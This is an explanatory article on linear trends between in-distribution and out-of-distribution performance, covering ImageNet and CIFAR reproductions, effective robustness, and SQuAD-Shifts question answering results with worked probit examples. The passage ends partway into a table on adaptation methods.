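# Linear trends between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in language tasks and reinforcement learning

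## What is the linear trend, and how is it measured?

The linear trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance appears only when many machine learning models are compared. When researchers plot each model's score on familiar data against its score on unfamiliar data, the points often lie close to one straight line. This pattern, also called accuracy on the line, first drew attention in image classification around 2019, and the best-measured cases still come from that field.

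In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source and procedure as a model's training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different source or procedure. For example, if a laboratory trains a tumour detector on tissue slides from three hospitals, the detector's score on new slides from those hospitals is an ID score, and its score on slides from a fourth hospital that stains tissue differently is an OOD score. This is a natural distribution shift because both sets of slides are real and unaltered. Adding artificial fog or noise to existing photographs creates a synthetic shift.

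### The scatter plot and its line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard experiment. Researchers train many models on samples from one distribution, varying the architecture, the random seed, the amount of data and anything else of interest. They score every model on an ID test set and an OOD test set, then plot each model as a point, with its ID score on the horizontal axis and its OOD score on the vertical. The models plotted together form the testbed, and the trend is a straight line fitted through their points.

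The line's slope is the number of OOD points that come with each extra ID point, and its intercept sets its height. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 means every model sits exactly on it. Because R² measures only predictability, models can lose twenty points on the new data and still have an R² of 0.99, as long as their scores stay close to the line.

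In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. They found that a model's accuracy on the new test set was roughly 1.69 times its original accuracy minus 72.7 percentage points. A model with 90% accuracy on the original test set should therefore get about 79% on the new one, and a model with 95% should get about 88%, so a five-point gain on the original corresponds to a gain of more than eight points on the new test set. The intercept of −72.7 doesn't represent a possible accuracy, since accuracy can't be negative. It only sets the height of the line over the range where the models' accuracies fall.

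The diagonal, where both scores are equal, is the natural reference. A slope above 1 beneath the diagonal, as here, means that better models lose less under the shift. With a slope of exactly 1 beneath the diagonal, every model loses the same number of points: progress carries over in full, but the gap never closes. A flat line is the bad case. ID scores go up, OOD scores stay where they were, and the apparent progress was progress on one test set. (R² is a poor guide here, since a perfectly flat line accounts for none of the variation, however neatly the points lie along it.)

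The linear trends do not follow from the older theory of distribution shift. That theory bounds the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy by some measure of distance between the two distributions, so models could fall anywhere in a band around the diagonal. Miller and colleagues point out that the observed trends are much tighter than such a band and clearly off the diagonal.

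### Why the axes use a probit scale

Accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, but a straight line can extend past both limits. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, the large photograph benchmark, has a slope of 1.11 and an intercept of −20.2 points, so it would predict −9% at an original accuracy of 10%. If a testbed covers a wide range of scores, the true relation therefore has to bend somewhere.

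The usual remedy is to stretch the axes. On a probit scale a score $p$ sits at $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the trend becomes

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + v .$$

On the probit scale, a score of 50% is at 0, 84.1% is at 1 and 97.7% is at 2. Going from 84.1% to 97.7% is therefore the same distance as going from 50% to 84.1%, which fits the common experience that the last errors are the hardest to remove. The logit scale, which is based on the logistic function, has nearly the same effect. The improvement in fit can be small. For the new ImageNet test set and one reproduction of CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 on ordinary axes and 1.0 on either the probit or logit scale. Rescaling matters most when the models range from very weak to very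 strong.

On probit axes, the slope no longer gives the number of OOD percentage points gained per ID point, as it does on ordinary axes. For example, on a probit line with slope $u = 1$ and intercept $v = -0.3$, a model that scores 50% ID scores about 38% OOD, while a model that scores 97.7% ID scores about 95.5% OOD. The gap between ID and OOD performance shrinks from about twelve percentage points to about two, even though the probit slope is exactly 1.

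Recht and colleagues also give a toy model in which the probit line comes out exactly. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(\text{skill} - \text{difficulty})$. If difficulties in both test sets follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1, \sigma_2$, then

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}} .$$

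Images that are harder on average lower the line, and a different spread of difficulty changes its slope. They offer this as an illustration and warn against treating it as the true explanation.

### Effective robustness

Once there is a trend, a model's OOD score by itself is a misleading measure of robustness, because most of it may simply reflect a high ID score. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as the part that the trend does not predict:

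$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)),$$

where $\beta$ is the OOD accuracy that the trend gives for a model with that ID accuracy.

In their example, one model scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and a second scores 90% and 76%. If we use the ImageNet line above as an illustrative trend, it predicts OOD accuracies of 68.6% and 79.7%, so the first model's effective robustness is +6.4 points and the second's is −3.7. The first model withstands the shift better than its ID accuracy predicts, but the second is still the slightly better choice for the new data because its OOD accuracy is higher.

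A model with positive effective robustness is not necessarily useful. Miller and colleagues note that a classifier that sometimes ignores the image and guesses at random lies above the probit trend but does worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested models on video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test, but for one common architecture this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore call for a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy caused by an intervention.

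### The image results

Recht and colleagues tested whether a decade of choosing models on the same test images had inflated accuracy scores, an effect called adaptive overfitting. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

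Both slopes were above 1, whereas adaptive overfitting should have produced diminishing returns, and so a slope below 1, because the newest models had the most chance to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concede that the experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder. They had some direct evidence from three ImageNet test sets built from the same pool of candidates, which differed only in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its class. Average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it, and all three sets gave a good linear fit. The line's height therefore depends on seemingly minor details of data collection.

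Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on a wider range of shifts and fitted a trend to the 78 that had ordinary training. On four natural shifts between datasets, the fit had an r² between 0.83 and 1.00. Most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on the line. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it raised models only about one or two points above the line, and not in every case. The quantity of data alone does not seem to explain these gains. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged. The trend was bent on ImageNet-A, a test set of images that ResNet-50 had got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, and stronger ones improved steeply.

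Miller and colleagues then trained more than 3,000 models, including neural networks, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of ID data moved a model along the line but rarely off it. However, how well a line fit the results varied a great deal from shift to shift.

| ID data and OOD data | What changes | R² of the fit |
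|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ImageNetV2 | Test set reproduced | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10.1 | Test set reproduced | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 | Same classes, another image source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10-C fog | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Wildlife photos from new cameras | 0.881 pretrained, 0.536 from scratch |
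| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | Artificial pixel noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.40 |

Camelyon17 is the most worrying row because it is a natural shift with medical stakes. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not help. Training with colour changes that imitate the differences between hospitals raised R² to 0.77, and combining this with averaging raised it to 0.95. However, all the models then had high ID scores, so it is hard to know whether weaker ones would have followed the same line.

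ID scores, plotted on the horizontal axis, can be misleading when the ID test set contains near-copies of training images. In an earlier version of the wildlife dataset, photographs from a single burst could land in both the training set and the ID test set. As a result, the correlation between ID and OOD scores largely broke down, and models pretrained on ImageNet formed an almost vertical band, with uniformly high ID scores and widely scattered OOD scores.

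Pretraining had mixed effects. Networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the CIFAR-10 line when they were fine-tuned (trained further) on CIFAR-10, but followed a different line, nearer the diagonal, when they were applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts and the averaged line

The trend could break if models rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand, from which a model may learn to recognise the ground. Relying on such a feature raises ID accuracy and can lower OOD accuracy, so one would expect at least some plots to slope downward.

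Earlier work had produced such departures under controlled conditions. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the points form a moon shape when a spurious correlation is present. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour partly predicted the label, some of which were mislabelled. When models trained until they fitted the wrong labels, the trend reversed, so that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Stopping training early restored the usual line.

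More recently, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025; published at ICLR 2026) that the trend appears so often because the OOD datasets in standard benchmarks lack the harmful shifts in shortcuts that they are supposed to test. On this view, a clean line results partly from which datasets people have collected.

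Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use a method called OODSelect to search OOD sets for subsets on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy disappears or turns negative. They find large subsets, which in some benchmarks contain more than half of the OOD examples. In one wildlife dataset, where the models had trained on three camera locations and were tested on a fourth, the aggregate trend masked systematic errors connected with daylight. A search for subsets with a reversed correlation will probably find some in most datasets, so the significance of the result depends largely on their further finding that the subsets are coherent in content. If that holds up, the averaged trend is real but is a poor guide to performance on any particular kind of example. The model with the best overall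 OOD score may be among the worst on night-time photographs, for instance.

### Two conditions for a line

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, begin by observing that classifiers agree with one another more than their accuracies imply. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their errors independently, the weaker would be right and the stronger wrong on 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this figure was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. Stronger models therefore mostly solve the images that weaker ones solve, plus additional ones. If the shift changes the frequency of each group of additional images by only a limited factor, gains in OOD accuracy stay roughly proportional to gains in ID accuracy. This explanation requires both the overlap in what models solve and the closeness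 of the two distributions. Mania and Sra construct three models with independent errors and a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its reproduction, and the middle model lands 16 points off the line through the other two. If each model had solved everything the weaker ones solved, the middle model could have been off by at most 5.5 points.

The Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues predicts a linear trend only for certain shifts. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The shift multiplies the centre by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and moves the centre in a random direction. For a linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, the probit-scaled OOD accuracy is then close to $\alpha/\gamma$ times the probit-scaled ID accuracy, with a deviation that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. The linear relationship fails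 if an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models, if pretraining data carry information about it, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size. Miller and colleagues tested the last of these on real images. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions gave the R² of 0.44 in the table, while noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images gave 0.93. This confirms one prediction of a very simplified model, but it does not explain why fog, for instance, produces such a close linear fit.

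### What text and agents would need

For the trend to carry over to language, the models in a plot would need a common ID distribution. Models fine-tuned on one dataset have this, but a language model trained on much of the web may not, and its training data may also include near-copies of the test items, as the wildlife models' data did. Stronger models would also need to get right nearly everything that weaker ones get right, which is doubtful when two models rely on different shortcuts. Finally, the new test items should not be chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. Most of these conditions plausibly hold for a group of new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, which are the closest text equivalent to the experiment of Recht and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the measure itself is also a problem, because an episode's return (the total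 reward collected) need not lie between 0 and 1 and so has no natural place on a probit scale.

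## Do question answering models follow a line on newly built SQuAD test sets?

The scores of more than 100 question answering models lie close to a straight line on each of four new test sets for SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built these sets and tested the models on them in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. One set repeats the original collection from Wikipedia, and the other three follow the same procedure with passages from the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon product reviews. Comparing results across the four sets separates the effect of years of competition on one test set from the effect of a new kind of text.

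### Extractive question answering and the F1 score

In extractive question answering, a system is given a passage and a question and must mark the part of the passage that answers the question. For example, one New York Times passage mentions that Robert F. Kennedy's family had 11 kids. If the question is how many kids he had, the system should mark "11". SQuAD contains over 100,000 question-answer pairs on more than 500 Wikipedia articles, according to *CAMEx* (2025), a paper on merging parts of neural networks that still uses SQuAD as a benchmark.

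The usual measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit. It treats the predicted answer and the reference answer as unordered collections of words, ignoring punctuation and articles. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference, recall $R$ is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "World Music Awards" and a system selects "World Music Awards in 2006". Then $P = 3/5$ and $R = 1$, so the answer scores 0.75. Each question has several reference answers, and the best match counts. The final score is the average over all questions, times 100. The answer above would score 0 under exact match, a stricter measure.

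F1 is therefore not strictly a proportion, although it runs from 0 to 100. An average of 80 could mean that 80% of the answers are perfect and the rest score zero, or that every answer partly overlaps with its reference. The usual justification for the probit scale assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Applying the scale to F1 is a convenience, and the only real test is whether it brings the points closer to a line.

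### Rebuilding the test set

Miller and colleagues obtained the original collection code from SQuAD's creators and used it where they could. For the new Wikipedia set, they drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 that the creators used, leaving out any already in the public training or development data. They took the text of each article from around June 2016, when SQuAD first appeared, so that changes in Wikipedia's language over time would not affect the results.

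The newspaper articles date from 2015, the Reddit posts are from January 2016, and the Amazon reviews are from the "Home and Kitchen" category. To match the passage lengths in SQuAD, the researchers sampled passages selectively and joined some neighbouring newspaper paragraphs, because these tend to be short. The new sets contain 7,938 questions from Wikipedia, 10,065 from the New York Times, 9,803 from Reddit and 9,885 from Amazon, compared with 9,533 in the original test set.

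Crowd workers wrote the questions using the original interface and instructions, with the same time per task and the same hourly pay, adjusted for inflation. For each paragraph, one worker asked and answered up to five questions, and at least two others then answered each question separately. The known differences from the original procedure are that the platform that had managed the original workers no longer existed, and that each new worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

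The official SQuAD test questions are secret, so developers had to upload a working model to a platform called CodaLab to get a leaderboard score. The researchers could therefore rerun every model with its original weights, settings and software. The models date back to 2016 and range from 54.7 to 95.1 F1 on the original test set. They include BiDAF, an early neural network for reading comprehension, as well as BERT and XLNet, pretrained language models fine-tuned for the task.

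### No flattening on new Wikipedia questions

A model's score can fall on a new test set for several reasons. Let $S$ be the original test set and $D$ the distribution it came from, and let $S'$ and $D'$ be the new test set and its distribution. If $F_S$ is a model's score on the questions in $S$, and $F_D$ is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of questions from $D$, the difference splits into three parts:

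$$F_S - F_{S'} = \underbrace{(F_S - F_D)}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}} + \underbrace{(F_D - F_{D'})}_{\text{distribution shift}} + \underbrace{(F_{D'} - F_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

The sampling error is easy to estimate because no one had used the new questions to choose a model. It is also small, with 95% confidence intervals averaging ±0.6 F1 on the new Wikipedia set. The distribution shift on that set should also be close to zero, since the source and procedure are nearly the same as for the original test set. A large drop would therefore point to adaptive overfitting, but the average drop was only 1.5 points.

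As with the reproduced image test sets, the shape of the plot is more informative than the size of the drop in scores. The points follow a line with an R² of 0.99, up to and including the strongest models. If years of competition had inflated the leaderboard scores, scores on the new questions would have leveled off among the latest models.

But the slope of this line is 0.92, whereas Recht and colleagues found slopes above 1 for the reproduced image test sets. Models that scored about 72 to 75 on the original questions mostly lost nothing on the new ones, while XLNet, at 95.1, lost 2.7 points. A small amount of adaptive overfitting that grew steadily with the leaderboard score would produce much the same pattern. The best reason to doubt this explanation is that people answering the same questions also dropped 2.7 points, from 95.1 to 92.4, and they had not been selected by years of competition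 on the test set. The new answer key is probably a little noisier or the questions a little harder, and either would lower high scores more than low ones.

Miller and colleagues also compared scores on the secret test set with scores on the development set, whose answers are public and which developers use heavily to choose between versions of a model. The two scores matched closely for all but three models, which their developers had trained directly on the development set. The comparison can therefore detect training on test answers, because it moves a model visibly off the line. Ordinary use of the same data to choose between models produced no comparable shift.

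### Larger drops on Reddit and Amazon

Because models' scores drop so little on new Wikipedia questions, most of the additional drop on the other three sets must come from the change of text. The linear pattern remains, but the lines lie at very different heights.

| New test set | Slope | R² | R² on probit axes | Average drop in F1 | Average human F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 92.4 |
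| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 3.8 | 95.0 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 14.0 | 92.2 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 17.4 | 92.1 |

Models that scored higher on SQuAD also tended to score higher on all four new test sets. In raw scores, ten extra points on SQuAD correspond to between nine and fourteen extra points on the new sets, and the gap between SQuAD and the Reddit and Amazon sets appears to be smaller for better models.

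Whether the gap is closing depends on how we measure it. AllenNLP's version of BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon, a loss of 21.0 points, while a standard BERT-Large model fell from 92.7 to 80.8, a loss of 11.9. But BiDAF's shortfall from 100 grew by a factor of 1.9, from 22.8 to 43.8, while BERT-Large's grew by a factor of 2.6, from 7.3 to 19.2. On probit axes, the slopes for all four sets are below 1 (0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, in the order of the table), so the steep raw slopes owe a lot to SQuAD scores being near the ceiling when Amazon scores weren't.

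An R² of 0.89 also leaves room for large differences between individual models. Two ensembles, Conductor-net and AVIQA-v2, both scored 85.5 on SQuAD. They scored 83.1 and 84.4 on new Wikipedia questions, but 62.3 and 70.3 on Amazon, a gap of eight points. The trend works well for predicting how a broad improvement in SQuAD scores carries over, but less well for choosing between two models with similar scores.

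The clearest outlier is the original XLNet model. It came first on both the old and the new Wikipedia questions, but its F1 score fell from 95.1 to 84.4 on the New York Times set, placing it behind more than 30 other models. A variant called XLNET-123, with almost the same SQuAD score, reached 92.8 there. The original XLNet's exact match score fell much further, by about 40 points, which suggests that it often found roughly the right place in the passage but marked the wrong boundaries. Miller and colleagues suspected differences in how the texts encode characters and punctuation, but the drop remained after they standardised both, and they give no other explanation.

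### A worked example

The results on Amazon reviews show what the probit scale changes in practice. Take BiDAF, at (77.2, 56.2), and BERT-Large, at (92.7, 80.8), and draw a line through the two points. In raw units, the slope is

$$\frac{80.8 - 56.2}{92.7 - 77.2} \approx 1.59 .$$

Jenga, another model on the leaderboard, scored 82.8 on SQuAD, 5.6 points above BiDAF, so the line predicts $56.2 + 1.59 \times 5.6 \approx 65.1$ on Amazon. XLNET-123 scored 94.9, 2.2 points above BERT-Large, so the line predicts $80.8 + 1.59 \times 2.2 \approx 84.3$.

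For the probit version, we divide the scores by 100 and apply $\Phi^{-1}$. BiDAF moves to (0.745, 0.156) and BERT-Large to (1.454, 0.871). The line through these points is approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Amazon}) = 1.01\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{SQuAD}) - 0.595 .$$

Jenga's SQuAD score is 0.946 on the probit scale. Applying the linear fit gives 0.359, and $\Phi(0.359) \approx 0.640$, so the predicted score is 64.0. The same steps give 85.4 for XLNET-123.

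| Model | SQuAD F1 | Raw prediction | Probit prediction | Actual Amazon F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenga | 82.8 | 65.1 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 85.7 |

The raw line is too high between the two reference models and too low beyond them because the points curve upward. The probit scale removes most of that curve. It also makes the shift simpler to describe, because with a slope so close to 1, moving to Amazon reviews lowers the score of each of these models by about 0.6 probit units, whatever its starting point.

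Four models can illustrate this but not prove it, and others fit the line much less well. The same probit line predicts 85.8 for the original XLNet, which scored 81.7. But across the whole testbed, the probit scale raises R² on Amazon from 0.89 to 0.94. It also helps on Reddit, but makes no real difference on Wikipedia or the New York Times, where the old and new scores are so similar that there is little curvature to remove.

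Exact match scores follow a line less closely than F1 scores, although exact match is a true proportion of right answers and so might be expected to suit the probit scale better. On probit axes, R² for exact match is 0.99 on Wikipedia but only 0.82, 0.83 and 0.88 on the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon sets. The average drops are also larger than for F1, at 4.6, 5.75, 20.0 and 24.8 points in the same order. A shift that makes models mark one word too many lowers exact match a lot but F1 only slightly, so part of the smoothness of the F1 trend comes from partial credit.

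### What fails to explain the drops

Reddit posts and product reviews might contain more questions of the kinds that were already difficult for models on Wikipedia. To test this, Miller and colleagues sorted the questions in SQuAD's development set into categories, computed each model's score in every category, and averaged these scores in the proportions found in the new test set. For example, if a model scores 100 on one type of answer and 75 on another, an even mixture gives 87.5 and a mixture of 30% and 70% gives 82.5. If the mixture of questions were responsible for the drop, the reweighted score would be close to the model's actual score on the new test set.

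Differences in the mix of questions did not account for the drop under any of the categories the researchers tried. Reweighting by type of answer (such as numbers, people, places or adjective phrases) predicted a loss of two to three points on Reddit, where the actual average loss was 14.0. Reweighting by syntactic divergence, which measures how much the sentence structure of the question differs from that of the answering sentence, predicted a loss of 1.9 points. The researchers also labelled 192 questions from each set by hand for the reasoning they required. Questions that require world knowledge to connect differently worded phrases made up 8.3% of the SQuAD sample, 20.3% of the Reddit sample and 18.8% of the Amazon sample, but reweighting by type of reasoning still explained almost none of the drop. Small differences in the number of words or sentences per passage didn't explain it either.

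Reweighting assumes that a model does equally well on each category in both test sets and that only the proportions of the categories differ. Its predictions were far too optimistic, so models must be doing worse within the categories. For example, a question with a number as its answer is harder for them in a product review than in an encyclopedia article. The categories are broad, though, and finer ones might capture more of the difference.

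Faulty questions are not the main cause. The researchers inspected over 1,800 Amazon questions on which crowd workers had disagreed, and removed bad questions and answers. On the cleaned subset, the average model score changed by less than 0.1 points. Ambiguity may play some part, since models lost less on questions where all the annotators gave the same answer. But that does not explain why the remaining questions are harder for models, and the people who answered them had much less trouble.

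### What the human scores rule out

The crowd workers would have made a weak human baseline, because they had no feedback and did not know how much detail a SQuAD answer usually includes. Three of the researchers therefore took the test themselves. Each practised on 500 training questions, compared their answers with the reference answers, and then answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from the original development set.

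The human average on SQuAD was 95.1, the same as XLNet's, so the two can be compared without a fitted trend. On Amazon questions, the human average was 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. XLNET-123 did better, at 85.7, but was still more than six points below the human average. The new Wikipedia set is arguably a fairer starting point than the original SQuAD test set because it has the same crowd workers and answer procedure as the Amazon set. From new Wikipedia to Amazon, the human average fell by 0.3 points, XLNET-123 by 6.5, BERT-Large by 10.0 and BiDAF by 20.3.

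Scores above 92 were clearly possible, so the Amazon and Reddit questions are not too ambiguous, nor their answer keys too noisy, for a system to do much better. A ceiling effect can't be the whole explanation either. High scores have less room to move in raw points, but on the probit scale the human average fell by only about 0.24 from SQuAD to Amazon, compared with about 0.6 for the models in the worked example.

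The human scores do not show that the new questions are equally difficult in every sense. A passage can demand more background knowledge without being harder for a reader who has that knowledge. People who have bought kitchen equipment and read online forums already know a good deal about what such texts mean, and a model trained on Wikipedia questions may not. For the same reason, the comparison isn't a clean test of human robustness to unfamiliar data, because the researchers were already familiar with product reviews, which are out-of-distribution for a SQuAD model.

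The human comparison also has practical limits, since the three participants had designed the study, practised on SQuAD's conventions, and answered only about a tenth of each test set. Their individual confidence intervals mostly extend 1 to 1.5 points on either side of the score. That is precise enough to establish a gap of six to ten points between people and the best SQuAD models on Amazon, but not to learn much about small differences in human scores between the test sets. Models trained on several question answering datasets narrowed the gap in some cases, but none reached the human scores.

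### Later uses of the test sets

Other researchers have since used the four sets, often called SQuAD-Shifts, to test whether one can find the line without labelled answers from the new domain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took pairs of models, treated one model's answers as correct, and computed the other's F1 score against them. They did this on SQuAD and on the Amazon questions for 99 models from the original testbed. These agreement scores also followed a line, with an R² of 0.94.

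The agreement line usually has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line on probit axes. One can therefore collect unlabelled passages and questions from a new domain, measure how often the models agree, fit the agreement line, and use it to estimate each model's score in that domain from its SQuAD score.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended the test to newer models with up to 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, Llama 2, Alpaca and Vicuna on SQuAD. All of them followed the same line on the new test sets, even though they had been pretrained on different collections of text. Image models pretrained on different data, by contrast, follow separate lines. The paper suggests that this is because the text collections resemble one another more than the image collections do, but it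 does not test this explanation.

For a group of such models, the estimates from agreement were off by an average of 3.6% of the true score on both Reddit and Amazon, and 1.6% on the New York Times. A standard method based on the models' own confidence was off by 19.1% on Reddit and 24.4% on Amazon. The comparison somewhat favors agreement, because the confidence method had to predict exact match instead of F1. On the new Wikipedia set, where there is very little shift, the confidence method did slightly better, with an error of 5.2% compared with 6.3% for agreement.

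Such estimates also depend on models making sufficiently different mistakes. When the researchers fine-tuned a single base model many times, the agreement line matched the accuracy line only if each run started with a different random final layer. Changing the order of the training examples, or which examples each run saw, made the models agree too much on the new text. This moved the agreement line towards the diagonal and made the estimates too optimistic. On Amazon, the estimates had an average error of 6.3% with different final layers and 16.2% with different subsets of the training data.

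A more recent experiment shows that the line can depend on which layers of a network are trained. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how unwanted behaviour spreads after fine-tuning, but it includes a test on question answering. The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 2,048 SQuAD questions, updating only a few consecutive layers at a time and varying the learning rate. They then tested the runs on SQuAD, on SQuAD-Shifts and on XQuAD, a set of SQuAD questions in other languages. Of the 22 lines they fitted on probit axes, 16 had an R² of at least 0.9. Training late layers gave shallower lines than training early layers, so a given improvement on SQuAD carried over less to the other test sets.

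In the image experiments, by contrast, most changes to training moved models along a common line. The difference is plausible, because restricting updates to the last layers limits what a model can learn in a way that changing the learning rate does not. But the evidence is still thin, since it comes from one base model and only 256 questions per test set. Scaling the original study's confidence intervals to 256 questions gives about ±4 F1 points for a single score, although the runs share some of this error because they answer the same questions. The test sets had also been public for years when Qwen2.5 came out, so its pretraining data may have included some of them.

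## Which question answering models leave the line?

Language models that have learned little or nothing from SQuAD usually do better on other question answering datasets than the linear trend predicts, while models trained on all of SQuAD mostly stay on it. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the ID dataset and 15 others as OOD datasets. Four of these are the SQuAD-Shifts sets, and the rest include questions about medical articles, film plots and CNN news stories, English exams from China, and *Jeopardy!* questions paired with search results.

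These shifts are less controlled than the move from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews, because the method of collecting questions often changes along with the text. Miller and colleagues note that human scores on SQuAD and the CNN dataset differ by 10 F1 points, so a model's drop on such a dataset is not entirely the model's failure.

Awadalla and colleagues plotted each model's F1 score on SQuAD's development set against its average F1 on the other 15 datasets, using logit axes, which place a score $p$ at $\log(p/(1-p))$. They fitted the baseline trend only to fully fine-tuned models. A model's effective robustness is therefore how far its OOD average lies above that of a fully fine-tuned model with the same SQuAD score.

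### Changes that leave models on the line

The standard way to fine-tune a model for SQuAD is to add an output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends, and update all the weights. When Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned models this way, architecture made no difference to robustness. Encoders such as BERT (which read a whole passage at once), decoders such as GPT-2 (which process text from left to right), and models that combine the two all lay on the same trend. Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness. Larger models did better on the other datasets mainly because they did better on SQuAD.

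Models trained with adapters, prefix tuning or LoRA, which train a small number of parameters and freeze the rest, were neither noticeably more nor less robust than models with all their weights updated, although updating fewer weights might be expected to preserve more of what a model learned in pretraining. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reported a similar result for image models. Across seven fine-tuning strategies, OOD robustness was stable except under linear probing, which trains only a final layer. Linear probing averaged 61%, while full fine-tuning had the highest average, 73%.

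Models trained with RXF or FreeLB also stayed on the line. Both methods try to make language models more robust by exposing them to small disturbances during training. Awadalla and colleagues note that earlier work had not tested these methods on question answering and had compared them with only a few other models. A method can look robust in such a comparison just because it raises the ID score.

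Consistent with this pattern, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that fine-tuned GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 models shared a line. The Llama 2 models included Alpaca and Vicuna, which had further training on instructions but still fell on the line once they were also fine-tuned on SQuAD. The same models shared a line in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

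That study also suggests why fine-tuned copies of one model can agree too much on new text. After light fine-tuning, they may all fall back on the same pretrained behaviour when the text is unfamiliar. Giving each copy of BERT a different random output layer helped only a little. The average error on Amazon questions was 14.7%, compared with 16.6% when only the order of the training data varied. Image networks trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data didn't have this problem, because any source of randomness made them diverge from one another.

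On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset from a different source than the training data, two ways of estimating accuracy from the agreement line were off by 2.1% and 2.9%. A method based on the models' confidence was off by 6.3%. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate gave an error of 2.5%, so fitting a line made little difference on this dataset.

### Models above the line

Models left the baseline when they learned the task from a prompt or from very few examples. In zero-shot use, the model receives only a passage and a question. In-context learning adds solved examples (here, one or four) to the prompt without changing any weights. Prompt fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to write the answer as text, instead of adding a new layer to mark the answer in the passage.

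| Adaptation method | SQuAD examples | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning with a new output layer | Full training set | Defines the baseline |
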